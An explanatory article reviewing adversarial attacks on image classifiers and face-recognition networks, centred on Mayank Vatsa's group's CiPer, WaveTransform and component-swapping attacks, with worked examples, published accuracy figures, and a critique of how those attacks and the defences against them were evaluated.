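# Adversarial perturbations made from an image's own components: the attacks of Mayank Vatsa's group

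## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what did Vatsa's group set out to change?

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person still sees the original content. The adversarial perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photo of a panda that a classifier labels correctly. After an attacker changes the photo's pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice, the classifier mislabels it.

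Most attackers compute those changes from a model. Between 2020 and 2022, the computer scientist Mayank Vatsa's group published three attacks that start from the picture instead. They use either the noise that a filter removes from a photo or the coarse and fine components that a mathematical transform splits it into.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label a random selection of photos "ostrich". On handwritten digits, optimised perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as large left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

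Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason for the gap. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by ε·m·n. This can be large even when ε is small, because a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise is not aligned with the weights, so its effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

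The cap ε, called the L∞ bound, is the most that any single pixel value may change. Digital images usually store values from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps.

For a real network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to make the model's error grow. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

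x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

x is the original image, x′ the adversarial example, y the correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made one digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

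FGSM takes a single step, and the gradient is only reliable close to where the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which clips any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, a conjecture that is well supported but unproven.

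Both methods are white-box attacks when used directly on their target, because they use the target model's parameters or gradients. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, note that outsiders often can't get these because developers usually keep their parameters private. A black-box attack doesn't use them. The common approach is to build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target.

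How often that works is called transferability. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples built on one small digit-recognition network caused a second network to err on 20.3% of digits, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Transferability depends heavily on the choice of substitute. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), examples built on models with adversarial training transfer significantly better than examples built on ordinary ones.

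Adversarial training is the main defence. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error stayed above 86%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one expression:

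min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations δ that the bound allows, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, their model kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 models tested at a bound of 8/255, and the most robust keeps 75.28%. The defence has improved a lot, but this model still gets about one attacked image in four wrong. The defence also reduces accuracy on clean images, where this model scores 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training.

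Robustness figures from around 2020 are somewhat suspect. That year Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a standardised set of attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), accuracy under attack was lower than originally claimed for all but one of the defences, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight. So if an attack from that period beat a published defence, the defence may already have been weak.

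### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Vatsa's group worked with spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness changes across an image, which FGSM and PGD don't use. In a photo of a house, the sky and plain walls are low-frequency content because their brightness changes slowly over hundreds of pixels. The joints between bricks, the edges of roof tiles and the leaves of a hedge are high-frequency content because they change from light to dark within a pixel or two. Someone who squints at the photo can no longer make out the bricks and leaves but can still see a house.

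A blurring filter removes fine detail from an image, roughly as squinting does. Subtracting the blurred copy from the original leaves the filter residual, which looks like a faint drawing of edges and texture mixed with grain from the camera's sensor. A wavelet transform also separates coarse content from fine detail, but it keeps every part. It splits the image into one coarse component and three fine ones, called subbands, which can be edited separately and then recombined. People can still recognize an object after losing much of the fine detail, so that detail is an obvious place to put a perturbation.

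### The 2018 face-recognition study

The group came to adversarial perturbations from biometrics. In 2018 Vatsa, Richa Singh and Akshay Agarwal were at IIIT-Delhi, and Nalini Ratha was at IBM's Watson research centre. Agarwal finished his doctorate in Delhi in 2020 and was a postdoctoral researcher through 2021 and most of 2022 at the University at Buffalo, where Ratha is now a professor. Singh was teaching at IIT Jodhpur by the spring of 2020. Vatsa is also a professor there, and his IIT Jodhpur page lists biometrics and trusted AI among his fields.

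With Gaurav Goswami, then at IIIT-Delhi and IBM's research laboratory in Bangalore, they asked whether an attacker needs gradients at all. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, designed five distortions by hand:

- black lines, one pixel wide, running across the whole image from its top and left edges to the opposite sides
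- bit noise, which flips one or more of the three most significant bits in randomly chosen pixels
- a mask over the forehead and brows
- a black band across the eyes
- a beard-shaped mask

The lines and the bit noise work on a picture of anything. The other three require software that locates the parts of a face.

The task was face verification, which means deciding whether two photos show the same person. The researchers tested four deep networks and one commercial matcher that does not use deep learning, all without further training. They used two databases: PaSC, with 4,688 frontal images of 293 people, and MEDS, from which they took 858 frontal images. In each test they distorted a random half of the images. The score is the genuine accept rate at 1% false accepts: set the system so that it wrongly matches 1% of pairs of different people, then count the share of same-person pairs that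 it accepts. The PaSC results, in per cent:

| System | Undistorted | Lines | Bit noise | Forehead | Eyes | Beard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial matcher | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| OpenFace | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 22.6 |
| VGG-Face | 54.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 24.0 |
| LightCNN | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
| L-CSSE | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 29.4 | 39.1 | 39.8 |

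With false accepts held to 1%, thin black lines cut the share of genuine pairs that VGG-Face accepted from 54.3% to 3.2%, a drop of 51.1 percentage points. (The study's text gives the drop as 28.1%, but that is the figure for MEDS.) The drop is larger than the distorted photos alone can easily explain. If the researchers distorted half the images at random, about a quarter of the pairs should contain no distorted image, and at the original threshold those pairs alone would have given VGG-Face a rate of 13% or 14%. The most likely explanation is that two different faces behind similar lines get high similarity scores. Holding false accepts to 1% then requires a stricter threshold, which also rejects some undistorted genuine pairs.

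Goswami and colleagues concluded that such distortions reduce the performance of deep networks more than that of the older kind of matcher, except when a mask hides part of the face. Their results support this for OpenFace and VGG-Face but not for L-CSSE, which lost 18.1 points (30% of its original score) when the lines were added, while the commercial matcher lost 16 points (40%). On MEDS, the matcher accepted only 24.1% of genuine pairs before any distortion, so its score could not drop by many points.

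The group also tested VGG-Face on PaSC with two existing attacks that compute their perturbations from a network, DeepFool and universal adversarial perturbations, and judged the damage equivalent to that of the hand-made distortions. But the hand-made distortions were much larger. Flipping a pixel's most significant bit changes its value by 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, and drawing a black line across a bright cheek changes the pixels it covers by more, whereas DeepFool's perturbations are nearly invisible. The study still shows that an attacker with no knowledge of the network can severely reduce its accuracy with marks that leave most of the face visible.

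The marks were also easy to detect. The researchers compared the activity in a network's inner layers with its average on clean faces and trained a second classifier on the differences. Using VGG-Face's layers, this classifier distinguished distorted from clean PaSC images with at least 99.7% accuracy for every hand-made distortion, though only 84% to 87% on MEDS. Correcting for the distortions was less successful. Switching off the most affected filters and smoothing the image raised VGG-Face's rate on distorted PaSC images from 14.6% to 24.8%, less than half of its original 54.3%.

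### Can the image supply the perturbation?

After 2018, an attacker could use gradient attacks, which are hard to see but require access to a model's gradients, or black lines, which require no model but are easy to see. In *Noise Is Inside Me!*, Agarwal, Vatsa and colleagues (2020) asked whether the image alone could supply the perturbation. A photo already contains noise from the camera and the surroundings, so they extracted it with ordinary filters and put it back in a different amount. They named the method Camera Inspired Perturbations, or CiPer.

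The group's second attack of 2020, WaveTransform, went back to gradients and used them to alter wavelet subbands. Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022) then combined the two approaches in *Crafting Adversarial Perturbations via Transformed Image Component Swapping*. They first manipulated an image's components without using a model, then ran PGD on the result to fool networks the attacker had no access to.

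| Attack | What the attacker needs from a model | Source of the perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CiPer (2020) | Nothing; the formula uses only the image | A scaled filter residual, added or subtracted |
| WaveTransform (2020) | Gradients | Changes to the wavelet subbands |
| Component swapping (2022), first stage | Nothing | Exchanged image components |
| Component swapping (2022), second stage | Gradients, which may come from a substitute model | PGD on the manipulated image |

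CiPer is the hardest case to explain with the account that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014, in which small changes do harm because they line up with a model's weights. On that account, a pattern made without using the model should be about as harmless as random noise of the same size. But a filter residual, unlike random noise, follows the edges in the picture. Adding it sharpens them and subtracting it blurs them, and networks that rely on edges and texture might all respond to that in much the same way.

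## Can noise filtered out of a picture make a classifier misread it?

CiPer takes two lines of arithmetic. The attacker starts from an image I, with pixel values between 0 and 1, applies a filter F, and subtracts the result from the original:

N = I − F(I)

N is the filter residual. The attacker then multiplies it by a number φ, which sets the strength of the attack, and either adds it to the image or subtracts it:

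CiPer-P: P = I + φN

CiPer-S: P = I − φN

P is the altered image. Neither line involves a model, so Agarwal and colleagues describe the attack as model-agnostic. They also say that an attacker can apply it in real time, which is plausible because a small averaging filter only reads a few neighbouring values for each pixel, while PGD runs the network forwards and backwards at every step.

### What happens to one pixel

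Suppose a pixel of value 0.8 has eight neighbours of value 0.5, and F replaces every pixel with the mean of the 3×3 block around it. The mean is (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9 = 0.533, so the residual is 0.267. With φ = 0.5, CiPer-P adds half the residual, raising the pixel to 0.933, and CiPer-S subtracts half, lowering it to 0.667.

The neighbouring pixels change in the opposite direction. If the rest of the picture is also 0.5, each neighbour has one bright pixel in its block, so its local mean is again 0.533 and its residual is −0.033. CiPer-P darkens it to 0.483, and CiPer-S brightens it to 0.517. Overall, CiPer-P makes the dot brighter and puts a faint dark ring around it, while CiPer-S makes the dot fainter and spreads some of its light over the surroundings.

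These are sharpening and blurring. Substituting N into the two formulas makes it explicit:

CiPer-P: P = I + φ(I − F(I))

CiPer-S: P = (1 − φ)I + φF(I)

When F is a smoothing filter, the first line is the usual formula for unsharp masking, the sharpening tool in Photoshop and GIMP. φ is the setting those programs call "amount". People commonly set it between 50% and 150%, so φ = 0.5 is at the low end of ordinary use. The second line is a weighted average of the picture and a blurred copy, and at φ = 1 only the blurred copy remains.

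All this depends on N keeping its sign, but the paper's text describes N as an absolute difference, while its equation is signed. The choice doesn't affect the bright dot, but it does affect a dark pixel of 0.2 among neighbours of 0.5. The local mean there is 0.467 and the signed residual is −0.267, so CiPer-P darkens the pixel to 0.067 and makes it stand out more. With the absolute value, CiPer-P would brighten it to 0.333, closer to its surroundings. Using absolute values would therefore produce a different attack from the one in the equation, sharpening bright spots, softening dark ones and making the whole picture lighter.

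### Which details the attack changes

In the signed form, CiPer with a smoothing filter mostly leaves coarse shapes alone. Imagine a picture of soft vertical stripes. The table gives the factor by which the attack multiplies their contrast, for a 3×3 mean and φ = 0.5, ignoring any values that have to be clipped:

| Distance between bright stripes | CiPer-P | CiPer-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 pixels | 1.67 | 0.33 |
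| 4 pixels | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 pixels | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 32 pixels | 1.01 | 0.99 |

CiPer-S removes two thirds of the contrast from the finest stripes and about 1% from the widest. Its 3×3 filter should do more harm to a CIFAR image than to a larger photo of the same object. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so a feature two to four pixels across might be a dog's eye or the wheel of a truck. In a photo 224 pixels wide, a feature of that size is more likely to be fur or the grain of a road.

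The size of the change also varies across the picture, from zero in flat areas to its largest at edges and isolated dots. The dot in the example moved by 0.133, or 34/255, which is more than four times the common L∞ bound of 8/255. To stay within that bound at that pixel, the attacker would have to reduce φ to about 0.12. The same φ produces a small perturbation in a picture of fog and a large one in a picture of gravel, so φ does not limit the size of the perturbation the way ε does.

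### How much of the residual is noise?

With an averaging filter, the camera noise that CiPer is named after is only part of N. For CIFAR images, N is probably mostly edges, because the images are much smaller than typical camera photos, and shrinking a photo averages away much of its noise.

Other filters leave different residuals. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its block. It removes isolated specks but leaves a long straight edge where it was, so its residual is closer to what people usually mean by noise. An edge-detecting filter's output is near zero in flat areas, so the residual I − F(I) there is almost the image itself, and adding it back would mainly brighten the picture. The same formula can therefore produce quite different attacks, and a result for one filter is weak evidence about the mechanism behind another.

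Agarwal and colleagues tried seven filters, but two of them, the average filter and the integral filter, were probably the same, because their entries are identical throughout the results. An integral image is a table in which each cell holds the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of it. A program can use it to find the sum over any rectangle with four look-ups, which makes it a quicker way to compute a box average. According to its MathWorks manual page, MATLAB's *integralBoxFilter* function returns local means over a 3×3 box by default. If Agarwal and colleagues used a function like this one, they tested only six different filters.

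### How far accuracy fell

They tested CiPer on five databases and five convolutional networks (image classifiers built from layers of learned filters), including ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-Face. Every network lost accuracy. The clearest figures are for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, similar sets of small photos with ten and 100 classes. The rows for one network, labeled Model 2 in the paper, show results for CiPer-S with the average filter. The approximate accuracies for VGG-16 were calculated from its two kinds of drop in accuracy.

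| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 2, CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 67.8% | 20.7 | 23.4% |
| Model 2, CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 34.8% | 30.3 | 46.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | about 75% | about 57% | 17.4 | 23.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | about 47% | about 33% | 14.4 | 30.4% |

VGG-16 lost more percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 but a larger share of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100, so which drop is larger depends on the unit. In their abstract, Agarwal and colleagues say that VGG-16's performance on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photos in 200 classes, fell by "more than 33%", but they don't say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. If a network starts at 50% accuracy, a relative drop of 33% leaves it with 33.5%, while a drop of 33 points leaves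 it with 17%.

These losses are notable for an attack that uses no gradients, but they are much smaller than gradient-based attacks can cause. Model 2 still classified about two thirds of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas PGD with a bound of 8/255 can bring an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy close to zero.

The low VGG-16 baseline is another reason for caution. A well-trained VGG-16 usually classifies more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but this one classified only about 75% correctly before the attack. It may have relied on fine detail more than a better-trained copy would. Poor training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Model 2 started with higher accuracy and lost slightly more points.

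The group also attacked networks that predict face attributes, such as whether a person is smiling. A ten-point drop in accuracy means something different for these attributes than for CIFAR-100 classes, because guessing is right more often on a yes-or-no question. Random guesses are right about half the time, compared with about 1% on CIFAR-100, and always giving the more common answer may do much better than half.

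### The missing strength setting

The results tables don't state φ, so a reader can't tell whether a softening too slight to notice or a heavy blur brought Model 2 down to 67.8%. This is the most serious gap in the reporting, because an attacker can do more damage by making a larger change.

It also bears on the claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier. Applying the formula requires none once φ is fixed, but somebody has to choose φ. The attacker could do this with a line search, trying values until one works, but that requires seeing the model's outputs. The attack would still be black-box, but the attacker would know something about the target. Searching separately for each image would also make the attack look stronger than any single φ could, since an image would count as a success if any of the values tried fooled the model.

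The choice of filter and sign raises a milder version of the same problem. Seven filters and two signs give fourteen variants, or twelve if the average and integral filters are the same. A researcher can pick out the most damaging variant from the results, but an attacker who can't query the target would have to guess, or test the variants on a substitute model and hope that the same one works best on the target.

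The group also reported image-quality scores, but a score that judges the altered image alone can't measure how much it differs from the original. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) describes BRISQUE, a well-known score of this type, designed to detect a loss of "naturalness" from the brightness statistics of a single image. Unlike PSNR, it doesn't measure the distance between two images. A sharpened photo can look natural and still differ a lot from the original.

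Another such score, NIQE, is hard to apply to small images. It compares the statistics of patches of an image with those of undistorted photos. According to the documentation of deepinv, a software library for image reconstruction, the score becomes less accurate when an image yields too few patches. IQA-PyTorch, a library of quality measures, lists the recommended block size as 96 by 96 pixels. A whole CIFAR image would cover only a ninth of one block. Enlarging the image would provide more pixels, but it would also smooth the picture, which changes the statistics that NIQE measures.

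Agarwal and colleagues also compared CiPer with universal adversarial perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once from a model and a collection of images, then can add to any picture. Both attacks take little computation at the moment of use, so the comparison is sensible. But the universal pattern comes from a network's errors, while CiPer builds a new pattern from each picture's own edges and texture. Finding out which kind of pattern is more damaging requires giving both the same size, and a reader can't check CiPer's size without φ. Random noise of equal size is another useful comparison, which Warnecke and Rieck (2026) made in *Almost for Free* for a similar attack based on edges.

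### Retraining and denoising

One of the defences the group tested was retraining the network on CiPer-P or CiPer-S images, but training on one variant barely helped against the other.

This result is to be expected if the two attacks are sharpening and blurring. A network trained on sharpened photos has learned to cope with exaggerated detail but has had no practice with photos in which the detail is missing. The result is weaker evidence of how hard CiPer is to defend against, because a developer who knows about the attack can generate both variants with almost no computation and train on a mixture of them, over a range of φ. That would be a much fairer test, and closer to the worst-case training that Mądry and colleagues proposed.

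The other defence was wavelet denoising, which shrinks or deletes the small values in an image's fine subbands on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Agarwal and colleagues found that it often reduced accuracy further.

However, denoising removes some real detail along with the noise, and a network trained only on ordinary photos may do worse on denoised ones even when they haven't been attacked. Testing the network on denoised clean images would measure this effect. The row for original images in the denoising results doesn't provide that measurement, because it repeats the accuracies from before the defence.

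The control matters because denoising can lower accuracy even without an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that a network scores 90% on clean images, 70% on attacked images and 60% on attacked images after denoising. If it scores 88% on clean images after denoising, then denoising does little harm by itself but interacts badly with the attack. If it scores 75%, denoising does a lot of damage by itself, and that damage can explain the fall from 70% to 60%.

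There is also reason to expect denoising to fail against CiPer-S in particular. With a smoothing filter, CiPer-S has already removed fine detail from the picture, and denoising removes more. CiPer-P exaggerates fine detail, so denoising should partly reverse it unless the denoiser preserves the strengthened edges. The results were mixed, and some of the CIFAR-100 accuracies rose after denoising. The tests show that this denoiser does not reliably undo CiPer's effects, but because a control is missing, they can't show how much of the remaining accuracy loss comes from the attack.

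## What happens when an attack changes or swaps an image's frequency components?

CiPer changes fine detail by a fixed formula. A wavelet transform gives an attacker more control, because the attacker can edit each subband separately.

### Four numbers for four pixels

The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of two by two pixels. Take a block with 0.8 and 0.6 in its top row and 0.4 and 0.2 in its bottom row. The transform replaces these values with four others:

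- the coarse value, half the sum of the pixels: (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 1.0
- the left column minus the right: (0.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2
- the top row minus the bottom: (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4
- one diagonal minus the other: (0.8 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0

The coarse values from all the blocks make up the LL subband, which looks like a half-size copy of the picture. The three kinds of difference make up the LH, HL and HH subbands. The original pixels can be recovered exactly from the four new numbers. Half their sum gives the top-left pixel, (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.8, and the same sum with some of the signs reversed gives each of the others.

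If an attacker raises one of the four numbers by 0.04, every pixel in the block changes by 0.02. Raising the coarse value brightens all four pixels. Raising the left-right difference brightens the left column and darkens the right, and raising the diagonal difference adds a tiny checkerboard.

LL is coarse only in a relative sense, so a perturbation confined to it need not look smooth. LL can hold a pattern that alternates from one block to the next. Such a pattern repeats every four pixels, or eight times across a CIFAR image.

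### Gradient steps on subbands

*WaveTransform* (2020) attacks these numbers with the network's gradients. The attacker chooses one or more subbands and runs a loop:

1. Split the current image into its four subbands.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each number in the chosen subbands, and move each number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Rebuild the image.
4. Clip any pixel value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original.
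5. Start again with the new image.

This is PGD with the steps taken on wavelet numbers instead of pixels, so it is a white-box attack. The group tried it on a CIFAR-10 network and compared it with the two standard gradient attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 94.38% |
| WaveTransform, LL only | 3.11% |
| WaveTransform, all three fine subbands | 1.03% |
| WaveTransform, all four subbands | 0.16% |
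| PGD | 0.06% |
| FGSM | 46.27% |

The near-tie between PGD and the attack on all four subbands is expected. Because the transform is reversible, both attacks can reach the same images within the bound, and they differ only in how they search for them.

The LL result is more informative. The attacker could adjust only the 768 values in LL, a quarter of the 3,072 in a CIFAR image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), yet the network then gave only about one correct answer in 32. A defence that guards only the finest detail would therefore miss a very effective attack.

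The results don't clearly show which frequencies matter most to the network. The attack on the fine subbands lowered accuracy by two points more than the attack on LL, but it also had three times as many numbers to adjust. Every attack brought accuracy close to zero, so small differences between them mean little. Repeating the test with a smaller ε would show the differences between the subbands more clearly.

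In another of the paper's tests, accuracy stayed well above zero. The network was 70.04% accurate when the group attacked the fine subbands and 58.36% accurate when they attacked all four, so adding the coarse subband lowered accuracy by a further 11.7 percentage points. This result is also a reason not to read too much into the CIFAR-10 table, since the full attack left more than half the images correctly classified.

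The group also tested transferability between two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The result for DenseNet-121 is 47.82% in a figure caption and 46.94% in the text. The two add up to 94.76%, a plausible clean accuracy for this network, so one may be the accuracy that remained and the other the drop. In any case, the attack cut accuracy by about half, which is substantial but far from the near-total failure in the white-box test. Both networks also belong to the same broad family. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, a 2025 paper on a later transfer attack, notes that existing attacks of its type still do poorly when the substitute and the target have different architectures.

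### Two defences against WaveTransform

The group tried smoothing the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that it slides across an image. Smoothing makes neighbouring weights more alike, so the network responds less to fine detail, but it did not help against the attacks. This makes sense for the attack on LL, because a smoothed kernel still responds to coarse changes.

Adversarial training worked much better. Two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with clean accuracies of 87.03% and 84.92%, still had accuracies of 60.81% and 62.73% under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet with the same clean accuracies. They are almost certainly the same models, so it is possible to check how strong WaveTransform was.

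The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. A third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that worsen the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes an error.

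| Model | Clean | WaveTransform | Square Attack alone | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 60.81% | 58.12% | 49.25% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 62.73% | 59.43% | 53.08% |

WaveTransform overestimated the robustness of these models by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. It did slightly worse than Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. If anything, the WideResNet comparison favors WaveTransform, because Croce and Hein used a slightly smaller bound there, 0.031 instead of 8/255.

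The choice of subbands can't explain the shortfall if the group attacked all four, since that attack can reach the same images as PGD. The search method is a likelier cause. Croce and Hein traced many failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, whose gradient can almost vanish when a model is very confident. An attack with these weaknesses can fool an undefended network on almost every image and still fail on many images against a defended one.

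### Where the best defences stand

The most robust CIFAR-10 models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026, the top-ranked model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Bunzel lists another model's AutoAttack score, 75.28%. That model ranks second because an attack adapted to its design reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy.

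ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos, is usually tested at a bound of 4/255. The 30 defended ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison have an average accuracy of 46.69% under attack and 73.12% on clean images. Adversarial training is part of the reason their clean accuracy is modest. Compared with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture, defended models' clean accuracy is lower by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

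Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a higher CIFAR-10 accuracy in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, using a network that was never trained on adversarial examples. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards agreement with its neighbours. The team first trained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify images. Its accuracy was 76.63% under attack at 8/255, compared with 64.98% without the predictive training.

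The oscillators start in random states, so the network's output for the same image can vary, and the attacker has to average gradients over repeated runs. Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack designed for such networks and don't treat their score as directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Randomised defences also have a poor record. Croce and Hein re-tested one with a reported robustness of 47.6% and measured 9.9%. The new result held up under a more careful evaluation than most of those early claims received, but other researchers haven't yet attacked it as persistently as they have attacked adversarial training.

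### Swapping components

*Crafting Adversarial Perturbations via Transformed Image Component Swapping* (2022) criticizes the usual attacks for treating an image as a single unit and adding noise to it. In the first stage, the group instead manipulated the image's components, without using a network or noise from outside the image. They did this to study how much each component matters to classification, and also proposed it as a practical attack. The findings guided the second stage, the PGD attack on unseen networks.

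The abstract and keywords mention wavelets and "partial swapping", but they don't specify which components the group swapped or what replaced them. The Haar block from earlier can illustrate the kind of operation involved. Suppose an attacker swaps its two non-zero differences, 0.2 and 0.4. Rebuilding the block gives 0.8 and 0.4 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.2 in the bottom row. The coarse value is still 1.0 and the block contains the same four pixel values, but two pixels have traded places. Each of them has changed by 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times the common bound of 8/255.

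So a swap can be large even though all its material comes from the image. This matters for the paper's main result, a success rate of up to 88.5% on ImageNet, against 53.8% for the attack the group describes as the state of the art. The comparison could be fair if the group measured the L∞ bound from the original photo, because both stages then had to fit inside it. If they measured it from the manipulated image, PGD could use its full allowance on top of the changes already made. The abstract doesn't give the bound or identify the networks or the rival attack.

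Another reason for care is that an "up to" figure is the best of many results. Transferability depends so heavily on the substitute that the best result is a poor guide to the typical one. An average over the same pairs for both attacks would be much stronger evidence. A high rate on ImageNet is believable in itself, though. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), which stretches and rotates blocks of the image while computing the attack, reports a mean of 84.4% in one test involving an adversarially trained network.

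*AdvSwap* (2025), a related attack by another group, is designed to fool the cameras of self-driving cars. It uses an invertible neural network to select high-frequency wavelet information to exchange between a target image and a second, guiding image. Unlike the first stage of the 2022 paper's attack, it therefore adds material from outside the target image.

### Was the attack "unsolvable"?

In the 2022 abstract, the group calls the attack "unsolvable using the current defense mechanisms". They tested it against adversarial training and found its effect hard to mitigate. This supports only the narrower claim that the defended models they tried did badly.

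If the whole perturbation stayed within a standard bound, the attack would be one of the many that adversarial training is designed to resist, and it could not push a defended model's accuracy below its worst case. AutoAttack only estimates that worst case, and a better attack can always lower the estimate. But the adapted attack on the second-ranked CIFAR-10 model lowered it by only about two points, which is far from a collapse. A transfer attack also has less information about the target than AutoAttack, which uses the target's own gradients.

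The claim was more plausible for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10 at the time. In 2020, AutoAttack cut one adversarially trained ImageNet model's accuracy from 63.4% to 27.6% at a perturbation bound of 4/255, so defended ImageNet models were fragile. The average accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is higher, at 46.69%, but more than half of the attacked photos are still misclassified.

If the swap exceeded the bound, those scores are weak evidence about it, because the developers never trained their models for changes of that size. The lack of a defense is a real weakness, but it is a poor reason to call an attack unsolvable when a developer could easily train on swapped images, as with CiPer. A proper test of the claim would include that training and an attacker who knew about it.

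### Which frequencies fool other networks?

WaveTransform's tests are also relevant to a longer debate about whether adversarial perturbations lie mainly in an image's fine detail. The group noticed that adversarial noise was strongest in the HH subband. *Trans-defense* (2025), which trains a network to remove perturbations, likewise found most of them in the fine subbands, with LL less affected.

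This shows where the noise is, which may not be where the network is vulnerable. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel spreads evenly over the four Haar subbands, so three quarters of it falls in the three fine ones. It stands out there because photos have so little content in those subbands. A defender can't simply delete them, because the network uses that detail too, and *Trans-defense* found that deleting them reduces accuracy on clean images.

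A better test confines the attack to one range of frequencies, as WaveTransform did. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran this test with PGD on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attack succeeded 79% of the time with low frequencies and 82.25% with high ones. The CIFAR-10 finding that either range is enough for an attack therefore also holds for a much newer kind of model.

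For transfer, however, much of the recent evidence favours low frequencies. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that low-frequency perturbations transfer well, especially to adversarially trained models. They also survive JPEG compression and rescaling, which tend to discard fine detail. The paper's attack exploits this by covering a low-frequency perturbation with high-frequency camouflage, which dominates until the target system compresses or rescales the image. The perturbation then takes effect.

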